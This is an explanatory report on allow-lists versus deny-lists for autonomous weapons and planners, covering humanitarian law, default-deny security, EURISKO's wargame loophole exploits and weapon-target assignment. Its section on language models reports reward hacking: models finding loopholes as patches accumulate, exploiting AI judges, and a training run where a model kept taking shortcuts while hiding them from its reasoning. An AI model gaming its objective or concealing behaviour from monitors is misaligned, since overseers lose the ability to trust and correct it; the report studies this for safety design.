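# Allow-lists and deny-lists for autonomous military actions

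## Permitted lists, forbidden lists and planners that optimize

An allow-list names the only options a system may choose, while a deny-list names the options it may not choose and permits all others. Armed forces use both to limit machines that act without asking a human before each decision. For example, a missile may carry an allow-list of radar signatures for the warships it can attack, and a military headquarters may keep a deny-list of hospitals and schools that nobody may attack.

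Allow-lists and deny-lists differ only in their default, which is how they treat an option that nobody thought of. An allow-list forbids such an option until somebody adds it, while a deny-list permits it until somebody notices it and forbids it. If designers knew every option a system would ever have, permitting all the good ones would produce the same system as forbidding all the bad ones. In practice they don't, because a new type of vehicle may drive into the area, or the software may combine two harmless steps into a plan that nobody foresaw.

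How much the default matters depends on how the system chooses actions. Many autonomous systems contain a planner, which is software that searches the options and picks the one that scores highest on its objective. If a deny-list omits a harmful option that scores well, a planner will tend to find it. An allow-list keeps the planner from using options that nobody has considered, including useful ones. In a new situation, the list may contain nothing suitable, so the system needs a fallback, such as holding fire, withdrawing or asking a human.

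### Autonomous weapons and their lists

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is close to the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The definition covers devices as old and simple as landmines, as well as the rapid-fire guns that ships use against incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. None of these needs artificial intelligence.

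Article 36, a British organization that works for public scrutiny of weapons, divides the operation of an autonomous weapon into three steps. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, the machine compares the data with a target profile, and the weapon applies force if the two match. A target profile is a set of sensor conditions, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal. An ordinary artillery shell needs no target profile, because a person has already decided where and when it should land. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly where or when. The profile has to substitute for that person's judgment, so the choice of profiles on the list matters a great deal.

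That list is the target library, the stored set of target profiles that a weapon may attack. Lists can also restrict weapon-target pairings, which assign a particular weapon to a particular target. A commander might allow a large bomb against a bunker in the desert but not against a truck in a town, even though both are lawful targets. Lists can also restrict an autonomous vehicle's maneuver set, the movements it may make. They could limit how low a drone aircraft may fly and how close it may come to other aircraft.

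People write most of these lists well before the weapon acts. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives; drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack; carrying out the mission; and assessing the results. An autonomous weapon operates only in the third phase. If it misidentifies a target, lethal force can follow immediately. The same mistake by a program that advises a commander does harm only if the commander acts on it.

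### The legal minimum

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whichever list a military chooses. Attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection when they surrender or when wounds leave them defenseless. An object is civilian unless it is a military objective, which means that its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

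Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker should expect from it is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

The rule on targets has the same default as an allow-list, since an object is civilian unless it meets the test for a military objective. For objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, the law also presumes civilian use in cases of doubt. But the test is hard to turn into a list that a machine can apply. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army uses it that way, so a list entry for such vehicles could become wrong within hours. Partly for this reason, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by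 nature", such as tanks and warships. Proportionality is even harder to turn into a list, because it depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes.

The ICRC concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must make sure in advance that every strike it could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This looks feasible only if the weapon can make just a few kinds of strike and those strikes are fairly predictable. A short allow-list fits that condition much more naturally than a deny-list, which permits every strike its writers did not exclude.

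### Default deny in computer security

Computer scientists have worked through the same choice. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one, "fail-safe defaults", a user has no access to a file unless a rule grants it. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting the principle in 1965, and engineers now usually call it default deny.

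They argued that the designers of a large system will think too little about some of the files, and that it is safer if those files stay closed. They also pointed out that wrongly refusing access is easier to notice than wrongly allowing it. If an administrator accidentally leaves a colleague off a list of permitted users, the colleague can't work and complains, and somebody corrects the list. If the administrator instead leaves an intruder off a list of excluded users, the intruder gets in and ordinary work carries on, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

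The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) applies the principle to the programs that run on an organization's computers. Application whitelisting (allow-listing, in the terms used here) lets only known good programs run, whereas conventional antivirus software blocks only programs it recognizes as bad. This makes whitelisting significantly better at stopping malware that nobody has seen before. The guide also describes a "graylist" of programs that nobody has classified. When one of these tries to run, the computer can ask the user or alert an administrator.

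They recommend allow-lists for computers at high risk, and consider the lists practical where an organization manages its machines centrally, runs a consistent set of programs and can pay staff to keep the list up to date. They think allow-lists are generally not feasible for a typical home or small-office computer. They also advise starting in an audit mode, in which the computer logs programs that aren't on the list but still lets them run, so that staff can see what the list would have blocked.

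The case for default deny is somewhat weaker for weapons than for files. Refusing access to a file is nearly always the safer mistake, but refusing to fire at a missile that is about to hit a ship may kill the crew. Mistaken refusals may also take longer to notice. An employee who can't open a file complains the same day, while a gap in a target library might be discovered only in combat. Identification is harder too, because a computer can establish exactly which file a user wants to open, while a weapon has to infer what a target is from heat, shape or radar, against an enemy who may be trying to deceive it. The argument about neglected cases therefore still applies well to weapons, but the argument that refusals are harmless and easy to spot applies only in part.

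### A worked example

Suppose a system has 1,000 options, 50 of them unacceptable, and a deny-list names 45 of those 50. That leaves 955 options open, five of them unacceptable. A system that chose among the 955 at random would make an unacceptable choice about 0.5% of the time. A planner instead chooses the option that scores highest. If that option is one of the five, the planner will choose it every time the same situation comes up.

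How often one of the five scores highest depends on the objective. If acceptability were unrelated to the score, it would again happen 0.5% of the time. But people mostly write prohibitions where the objective favors something they don't want. For example, a planner might score plans by the number of enemy rocket launchers they destroy, against an enemy who parks launchers next to hospitals. Many of the highest-scoring strikes would be unacceptable. If each unacceptable option is ten times as likely to score highest as each acceptable one, the planner chooses an unacceptable option 5% of the time. If it is a hundred times as likely, the figure is 34%. Forbidding 45 options doesn't change the objective, so the planner tends to move to the "nearest unblocked strategy", the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. The term comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a reference-site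 article about AI alignment.

Suppose the designers instead write an allow-list of 200 options, and each option they clear has an independent 1% chance of being unacceptable. The list then contains two unacceptable options on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. It also excludes about 750 of the 950 acceptable options. If the designers could not predict which options would be most useful, the list has about a one in five chance of including the best acceptable option.

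On these numbers, a planner is somewhat more likely to end up with a bad option under the allow-list than under the deny-list, because two bad options in 200 is a higher proportion than five in 955. The comparison reverses when the planner improves. Suppose a better planner finds 2,000 options, of which 100 are unacceptable. The unchanged deny-list still includes 45 of them and now misses 55. The allow-list has the same 200 entries, and the expected number of bad ones is still two.

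The table shows how the chance that the planner chooses an unacceptable option changes with how much more likely each unacceptable option is to score highest than each acceptable one.

| List | Options open | Unacceptable options among them | Equally likely | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-list, 1,000 options exist | 955 | 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 34% |
| Deny-list, 2,000 options exist | 1,955 | 55 | 2.8% | 22% | 74% |
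| Allow-list | 200 | 2 on average | 1% | 9% | 44% |
| Allow-list after a second check | about 198 | 0.2 on average | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

An allow-list is still vulnerable to optimization, since the planner will choose a bad entry if that entry scores highest. But the list is finite, so people can check every entry. If the designers recheck the 200 entries and catch nine in ten of the remaining errors, the chance of at least one bad entry falls from 87% to 18% (last row). Checking the deny-list equally well would mean going through all 955 options it leaves open, and later all 1,955, and nobody could list the additional thousand without the better planner.

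An easier way to check a deny-list is to run the planner in simulation, see what it chooses and forbid whatever is unacceptable. This is worth doing, but it finds only the options that score highest in the situations the designers thought to simulate.

Two assumptions make the allow-list look better, or at least simpler, than it is. One is that errors are independent. Reviewers who share a blind spot will clear a whole group of bad entries, and a second check by the same reviewers would then catch far fewer than nine in ten. The other is that each entry is a single fixed option, which is almost never true for weapons.

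### The width of an entry

In practice, an entry describes a category and the criteria for belonging to it. The width of an entry is how much its criteria cover. Article 36 illustrates this with mines. An anti-personnel mine might explode under anything heavier than 10 kilograms. The people who lay it intend it for enemy soldiers, but its entry also covers civilians, livestock and every vehicle on the road. An anti-vehicle mine might explode under anything heavier than 150 kilograms. Its entry is narrower, because fewer things weigh that much, but it still covers a civilian bus as well as an army truck.

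Matching can produce false acceptances, where something matches an entry it should not, and false rejections, where something fails to match an entry it should. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because different fields use them in opposite ways. Article 36 uses "false positive" to mean applying force to something that was not the intended target, which is a false acceptance. Sedgewick and colleagues use it to mean blocking a program that the organization has authorized, which is a false rejection.

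Widening an entry generally reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. In software, for example, an administrator can permit every program in a certain folder. This entry rarely needs updating, but any malicious program that gets into the folder will run. Or the administrator can permit a program by its cryptographic hash, a value computed from the exact contents of the file, which in practice no other file shares. This entry lets nothing else through, but every update to the program changes the hash, and the computer will block the new version until somebody adds it. If nobody removes the old hashes, the computer will also keep running old versions with known security holes, which is a kind of false acceptance. A narrow target profile can similarly miss a real target whose sensor data doesn't match it closely enough, and someone has to revise it as the enemy's equipment changes.

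How often a weapon strikes the wrong thing depends on its surroundings as well as on the list entry. Article 36 considers a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general. If one armored vehicle and nine civilian cars are in the area, and the weapon is equally likely to strike any of them, it has a nine in ten chance of hitting a civilian car. If there are no civilian cars in the area, the same entry does not cause this error. The ICRC similarly compares a profile for a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which fleeing civilians in similar trucks could easily match. A military can therefore compensate for a broad entry by limiting where and when the weapon is active, or by keeping civilians out of the area. The rules for some landmines take this approach by requiring fences and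 guards, which work only while they remain in place.

With a deny-list, the two errors have the opposite consequences. If a weapon holds fire when it detects an ambulance, a false acceptance spares a military truck that looks like one, and a false rejection destroys a real ambulance. Article 36 objects to such profiles of protected things for several reasons. Ambulances come in many shapes, and their markings are not always visible. The profile also reverses the legal presumption. The law treats things as civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but this weapon would treat a thing as protected only if it displayed the right signs. And commanders who trust the weapon to spare civilians may use it where they would otherwise have held back.

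The last of these objections seems the most serious because it would apply even to a fairly accurate detector, but it is an objection to relying on the profile rather than to having one. Article 36 accepts that some cases are less contentious, such as a missile-defense gun on a ship that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It also suggests that commanders assess the expected civilian harm as if no such safeguard existed. Under that rule, adding a deny-list to an allow-list could reduce harm without becoming a reason to permit more attacks.

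Wide entries also give a planner back some of the freedom that an allow-list takes away. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* has a puzzle that shows how. Somebody has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers", "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" all fit these answers, each more narrowly than the last. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" fits too, but it is useless for judging any new number. If a planner looks for the largest number in the category, it chooses 19 under the narrower descriptions. Under "all odd numbers" it can choose an astronomically large number that has almost nothing in common with the examples, and a better planner will go further out than a weaker one. The list has no more bad *entries* than before, but the number of bad options inside an entry has grown, just as it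 did for the deny-list when the planner found 2,000 options.

The article advises drawing each category as narrowly as possible while keeping it simple enough to cover new cases. Sufficiently strong optimization might still find a dangerous instance inside the category. As one precaution, the article proposes that the planner flag any step unlike those previously approved, so that a person can check it before the system acts. Like the graylist in software, this has the drawback that somebody must be available to answer. That is realistic for a strike that staff plan over several hours, but much less so for a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile.

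## EURISKO's wargame fleets: rules changed after each win

An early example of a planner getting around prohibitions comes from tournaments of the science-fiction game Traveller. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, then fought the other players' fleets in knockout rounds. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a Stanford University computer scientist who had never played the game, won with a fleet he had designed using his program EURISKO. The organizers changed the rules to remove most of the fleet's unusual features, and in 1982 Lenat won again with a very different fleet.

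### How EURISKO searched

The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat counts about 50 parameters for each ship, such as armor and engine power, with roughly ten possible values each. That allows about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts by hand, including the weapons, the kinds of damage and the idea of a battle. He also gave EURISKO a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program changed the fleet, at first at random, and simulated a battle between two versions. It then listed the differences between the winner and the loser and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favored the winner. It tested these rules against earlier battles. If more than one passed, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between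 them. The rules that passed these tests guided later changes.

EURISKO's simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armor to be immune to energy guns, so the program cut its rating of those guns from 500 to 100 out of 1,000. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the total at about 10,000 simulated battles. The program kept whatever won, whether or not it fit conventional ideas of a navy.

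### The 1981 fleet

Most entrants brought about 20 lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run a computer model and concluded that the best possible fleet was about 20 giant ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, and 75 of them were of one slow, heavily armored type with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

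Some features of the fleet worked only because of quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 82 people aboard dropped to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship, so agile that almost nothing could hit it. EURISKO found this idea by accident, when a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle after the rest of its fleet was gone.

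Lenat won the final because of the tiny ship. He pointed out to his opponent that if the battle went badly for EURISKO's fleet, he could leave only that ship in the line, withdraw and repair the others, and then start the battle again, as often as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting. Lenat acknowledges that the program had found loopholes in the game, and that little of what it found might apply to real naval design.

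### New rules and a second win

The organizers banned repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless. They also banned a fighter that EURISKO had designed. Fighters normally travelled to the battle aboard a carrier, but these had just enough equipment to get there by themselves and jettisoned it once in action.

The organizers also changed the rules to slow the exchange of damaged ships for fuel tenders. Every fleet had to keep a certain share of its tonnage out of the fighting, in ships that served as tenders. Lenat and EURISKO used warships for this, and whenever a ship at the front suffered moderate damage, it traded places with one of them. The rules had explicitly allowed the trade, but other players had used it only in desperation.

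In a companion paper, Lenat writes that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of them, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. This served part of the purpose of the old trade with the tenders, getting a damaged ship out of the line, so it fits the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy fairly well.

The rest of the 1982 fleet fits less well. The main ships of 1981 were slow and heavily armored, while most of those in 1982 were very fast and had no armor. The program's general design rules carried over, including one that recommended a nearly extreme choice in almost every design decision. That rule quickly led EURISKO to a ship with enormous firepower and practically no defense, which decided the 1982 final. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament,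 and that in the first year the program could not have found a winning fleet in that time. So the bans removed particular designs but not the program's means of finding new ones, and the search went faster the second time.

The organizers planned more changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that a ship could jettison. Lenat did not compete again. By his account, the organizers had asked him not to and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won.

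The Traveller rulebook was already an allow-list in one respect, since players could use only the components it described. But they could combine those components fairly freely, and Lenat attributes much of EURISKO's success to lucky interactions among the rules. An allow-list of parts gives much weaker protection than an allow-list of complete plans.

### How much Lenat did by hand

Lenat let the program run overnight and read the results each morning. He deleted rules that he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO about 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He credits EURISKO with all the innovative designs, but it found one of them, the self-transporting fighter, more or less by accident and did not recognize its value.

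A skeptical post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, argues that even 40% is probably too much credit for the program, because Lenat was trying to promote it. On this view, Lenat won the tournament, and EURISKO was a tool that saved him tedious calculation.

That dispute matters more for the history of AI than for the choice between allow-lists and deny-lists. Either way, a search for winning fleets turned up new loopholes soon after the organizers closed the old ones. But the case is weak evidence of what a program would do without someone like Lenat to pick out its best ideas.

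### The argument in general form

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, set out the general argument in the Arbital article on nearest unblocked strategies. It goes in a loop:

1. A planner finds the option that scores highest on its objective, and its designers see that the option is bad.
2. They add a penalty that is meant to exclude it. The planner settles on something acceptable, and the problem appears to be over.
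3. The planner improves, and new options come within its reach.
4. The best of these is likely to be very similar to the original bad option, with the smallest change that avoids the penalty. The designers add another penalty, and the loop starts again.

The new option resembles the old one because options similar to a high-scoring one often score well for the same reason. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. When the designers forbid heroin, it plans to give them cocaine instead.

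Yudkowsky expects this to happen only under three preconditions, one of which is that the planner chooses actions for their results. Blocking an action then leaves its result as attractive to the planner as before, and a similar action may lead to it.

The domain must also have too many alternatives for anyone to list. Someone who forbids the center square in tic-tac-toe can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent to it, but someone who forbids a drug can't be certain that no other chemical is equivalent.

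The remaining precondition is that the designers have not fully specified what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they do not have to keep adding to a list of forbidden moves.

Traveller clearly meets the first two. Whether it meets the third depends on whose values we consider. Lenat wanted to win, and the rules defined winning exactly, so he had nothing to patch. The organizers presumably wanted a good contest between plausible fleets, and according to Lenat they were chagrined that such a bizarre fleet had won. They couldn't write "plausible" into the rules, so they banned implausible things one at a time.

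Yudkowsky concludes that AI systems should use only strategies from conservative categories that people have actively permitted, since a deny-list leaves more strategies open as the system improves. He also worries that developers under pressure to get today's system working may take a period without problems after each patch as evidence that the next system will be safe.

### Two replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the article's comments that the reasoning was basically sensible, but he took it mainly as an argument against a whole way of building AI. He thought a system that maximizes something, with an improvised penalty to rule out some of the bad solutions, looked "totally doomed" for a wide range of reasons, so he didn't expect reasonable people to keep patching one. He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly should build a system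 that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky doubted that this would avoid the problem, because he expected even systems designed to do what a person would approve of to maximize something over a rich set of options at some point.

Christiano's advice seems right for someone starting from scratch who can choose any design. It helps less with software that people already build in the way he criticized, such as programs that assign weapons to targets, which commonly maximize an explicit score within constraints.

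Stuart Armstrong, also an alignment researcher, proposed that systems learn from patches. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and after they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. The robot could instead treat these rules as examples and infer from what they have in common that it should not break vases. With enough examples, it might infer prohibitions quite unlike any that people had given it. Armstrong left open whether this can work, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

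In this report's terms, Armstrong would replace many narrow deny-list entries with a few wide ones whose boundaries the system learns. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about this in his article because he thinks a set of examples made by people is unlikely to cover everything they care about. If it doesn't, a planner could still find the places where the learned boundary is wrong.

### Tests on language models

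Researchers have recently tested related questions on language models, mostly with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Reward hacking means earning the score in a way the trainers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two somewhat overlapping remedies for it: changing what the model is rewarded for, and fixing the environment so that the model can't bypass the task. Adding entries to a deny-list is the second kind, because it leaves the objective unchanged.

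Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built a system very close to Yudkowsky's loop. They set up 72 simulated systems of rules, in areas such as finance and healthcare, and trained a model to propose strategies that scored well under them. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a written patch that forbade it, and later strategies that violated the patch earned nothing. For 32 of the systems, they started from real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered about 61% of them. The same model without the training, given the same kind of growing list of patches, found 43%. As the patches accumulated, the trained model moved on to subtler loopholes. Heavier penalties slowed this but did not stop it.

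The experiment was rather favorable to loophole-hunting, because strategies earned a bonus for beating the best score so far. Another language model also stood in for society and calculated the outcomes. The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that a deny-list growing by one entry per offense can fail to catch up.

Researchers can also predict, to some extent, which loophole a model will exploit next. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems and used other models to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket. Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each kind of worthless answer and multiplied this by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model came to exploit a loophole, the first one it exploited had the highest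 product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that loophole in only six. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one kind of answer by rule, and in three they correctly predicted which kind the model would exploit instead.

This suggests that the "nearest" strategy, the one the system turns to next, is one that it already tries fairly often and that the list fails to catch. It need not resemble the forbidden one.

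The judges are also relevant to Armstrong's proposal, because each applies a learned boundary. One judge accepted almost no worthless answers, and the model never managed to exploit it. Another graded about 98% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A learned boundary can therefore resist exploitation, but its accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence that it will. The model did not exploit any judge on easy problems, where it could often earn the reward honestly. A planner may similarly be most likely to exploit gaps in a list when the legitimate options score badly. However, the model rarely gave worthless answers on its own, so the researchers had to train it to produce some before the experiment.

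In a case at Google, the model continued the unwanted behavior but mentioned it less often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that penalized a model for shortcuts it discussed openly in its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's full safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute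 to any product.

The penalty applied to what the model wrote, so the smallest change that avoided it was to keep taking the shortcut but leave it out of the reasoning. A military could run into the same problem if it checked a planner's explanations against a deny-list and then trained the planner on the results.

The newest models may misbehave less in general, which would make each gap in a deny-list less dangerous. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even if that is right, it would not show that prohibitions caused the improvement.

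### How a fielded military planner differs

EURISKO had thousands of practice battles, and the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiment made 76,800 scored attempts in each run. A planner in the field cannot get this kind of practice from real operations, because nobody can repeat a strike to see which version scores better. If it had to learn from experience, it would find loopholes slowly, but a planner that searches afresh in each situation does not need to learn. Once somebody forbids its best plan, it will produce the second-best the next time it runs.

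EURISKO competed entirely within Traveller's rules, so the trick with 101 crew members really did keep ships fighting. If military planning software exploited a similar error in its combat simulation, the plan would probably fail in practice, giving the software's owners a strong reason to correct the error. A gap in a deny-list may not cause such a failure, because a strike that the list should have forbidden can still destroy its target as planned.

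A deny-list could be complete for some small military problems. If a planner only has to assign four interceptors to four incoming missiles, one to each, there are 24 possible assignments, and staff could examine all of them in advance. A planner that also chooses routes, timing and the order of attacks has a problem much more like fleet design.

The Traveller organizers could watch the winning fleet in action and had a year to respond, and the only harm was a disappointing tournament. In war, people may discover a gap in the rules only after a strike has killed someone, and the enemy keeps changing the situation in the meantime. Human review would help, but it takes time. Lenat reviewed EURISKO's results after every 12 hours or so of computing, and he was looking for ways to win, not plans to forbid. A system that acts without asking a human before each decision leaves no time for such a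 review during the operation.

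## Weapon-target pairing: banning one match and getting its equivalent

Deciding which weapon to fire at which target suits a planner because people can specify the options and the objective precisely. The effect of a prohibition is also easy to see, since simple arithmetic shows which option the planner will choose instead.

### The assignment problem

Suppose a force has several weapons and faces several targets. In the weapon-target assignment problem, each target j has a value Vⱼ, which represents how important it is to destroy, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j. The planner sets xᵢⱼ to 1 if weapon i should go to target j, and to 0 otherwise. It can use each weapon at most once. Its objective is to minimize the expected value of the targets that survive:

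Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

For each target, the product after Πᵢ is the probability that it survives everything the force sends against it, assuming that each shot succeeds or fails independently. A weapon sent elsewhere multiplies this probability by 1. Σⱼ adds the results over all the targets. For example, if two weapons with a 60% and a 50% chance of success both go to a target worth 10, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. The 60% weapon alone would reduce the expected value to 4, so the 50% weapon removes only 2 more. It would remove 2.5 if sent against an untouched target worth 5.

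The best assignment quickly becomes hard to find as the numbers of weapons and targets grow. Ten weapons and ten targets allow 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, assignments, since each weapon can go to any of the ten targets or stay unused. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A program can instead look for a good assignment rather than the best one. One simple method makes the most valuable pairing first, then the next most valuable, and so on.

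A deny-list sets xᵢⱼ to 0 for every pair on the list, and an allow-list sets it to 0 for every pair not on the list. Both use the same constraint and differ only in whether they permit unlisted pairs by default. Ten types of weapon and ten types of target make 100 pairs, few enough for a staff to review one by one. Adding an eleventh type of weapon creates ten pairs that nobody has considered, which a deny-list permits and an allow-list prohibits until someone changes the list.

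### Four weapons and one target

In an invented case, a planner has one target and four weapons, and may fire one weapon. Expected civilian harm here means the average number of civilians the strike would kill or injure.

| Weapon | Probability of destroying the target | Expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8 |
| B | 0.88 | 8 |
| C | 0.85 | 7 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The objective doesn't account for civilians, so the planner chooses A. A commander who thinks a harm of 8 is too high forbids A. The planner then chooses B, which is just as harmful and slightly less likely to work. The commander forbids B as well, and the planner chooses C, so two prohibitions have lowered the expected harm only from 8 to 7.

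This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, like EURISKO's fleets. A, B and C probably score well because they share a feature, such as a large warhead, that also endangers civilians. B is a particularly bad result because it is no safer than A and less likely to destroy the target.

A third prohibition would leave only D. But suppose the force then receives weapon E, with a probability of success of 0.87 and an expected harm of 9. E isn't on the deny-list, so the planner switches to it. If the commander had permitted only D from the start, the expected harm would have been 0.5 both before and after E arrived, but the probability of success would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.60.

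The ban reduces effectiveness much more against a hardened target, such as a concrete bunker, if D's probability of success there is only 0.05. The list then contains no useful weapon. The planner would still fire D and endanger civilians for very little benefit, because the formula doesn't penalize firing and even a 5% chance improves the score. The designers have to add a fallback, such as a rule to ask a human when no permitted weapon has at least a 30% chance of success.

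If the force has many weapons of type D, permitting only D looks better against the ordinary target and worse against the bunker. Two of them have an 84% chance of destroying the ordinary target (1 − 0.4²), almost as good as C, with a combined expected harm of 1 if the harm adds up. Against the bunker, the force would need 18 of them to reach a 60% chance, with an expected harm of 9, which is more than A causes. The list permits every one of those shots because it restricts individual weapon-target pairs, while the harm comes from all the shots combined. The plan might also fail, because the formula assumes that the warheads fail independently, and 18 small ones could all fail against the same concrete. *Distributed Marginal Return* recounts that some researchers have added a limit on how many weapons can go to each target, which would close this particular gap.

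### Limiting the harm instead of the weapon

The commander could instead set a ceiling of 1 on the expected harm, whatever the weapon. With one shot available, the planner again chooses D. The ceiling also excludes E, as long as somebody has estimated E's harm correctly. But if somebody estimates C's harm at 0.9 instead of 7, the ceiling allows C, and the planner chooses it over D because C is more likely to destroy the target.

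As with bad entries on an allow-list, even rare errors add up. If 20 weapons exceed the ceiling, and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrongly estimated below it, there is a 33% chance that at least one gets through.

The ceiling also needs a default for weapons whose harm nobody has estimated. If the software treats a missing estimate as zero, every unexamined weapon passes, as it would under a deny-list. Rejecting any weapon without an estimate, as an allow-list would by default, seems clearly better here, although it doesn't protect against wrong estimates.

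Another approach is to change the objective. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, and considers the assignments in which neither objective can be improved without worsening the other. If civilian harm replaced cost, B would be ruled out, but A, C and D would remain. A planner could then combine the two objectives by subtracting a penalty for each unit of harm. It would choose A if that penalty were less than 4% of the target's value and D if it were more, but never B or C.

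This is better than banning A because it removes the incentive to look for A's nearest equivalent. But somebody still has to choose the penalty, and the legal rule of proportionality doesn't specify a number. The wrong estimate for C would also still cause the planner to choose wrongly unless the penalty were above about 60% of the target's value.

### What commanders decide in advance

The US Army's attack guidance matrix, a table that the commander approves, is close to a list of permitted pairs. It specifies which targets to attack, when, by what means and to what effect. An example in the field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) matches field artillery with enemy rocket launchers, drones with Tor air-defense missiles, and jamming with a ground station that controls enemy drones. A separate table sets standards for the information about each target. In the example, a report of a Tor must reach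 the weapon within 15 minutes and give the Tor's location to within 200 meters. If a report falls short, somebody must confirm the target before an attack.

The matrix also has a column for restrictions that narrow the entries considerably, such as limits on estimated civilian harm or on the amount and type of ammunition. Without a limit on type, "field artillery" would cover many different shells, and a limit on the amount would rule out the plan to fire 18 weapons at one bunker.

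The Army advises staffs to name both a primary and an alternate means of attack. This deals fairly well with the problem of substitutes. If the primary is unavailable or unsuitable, the commander has already approved the alternate and doesn't have to accept whatever scores next highest.

But the matrix is much looser than a true allow-list. Staff may depart from it after weighing the risks, and when an unplanned target appears, they decide whether and when to attack it rather than automatically ruling it out. Software that enforced the matrix strictly would be less flexible than the officers who use it now, but if it treated the matrix only as advice, it would need some other limit.

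Armies also restrict fire by place, using lines and areas on a map that the US military calls fire support coordination measures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) divides these into permissive and restrictive measures. In a free-fire area, any weapon system may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set up the area. Beyond a coordinated fire line, ground units may fire conventional weapons at surface targets without this coordination, as long as they stay within the boundaries of the headquarters that drew the line. A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack surface targets on similar terms.

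Permissive measures only remove a coordination step. The rules of engagement and the law of war still apply to any attack inside the area. An allow-list of places therefore doesn't authorize attacks on everything in them, and a programmer who treated a free-fire area as if it did would be making a serious mistake.

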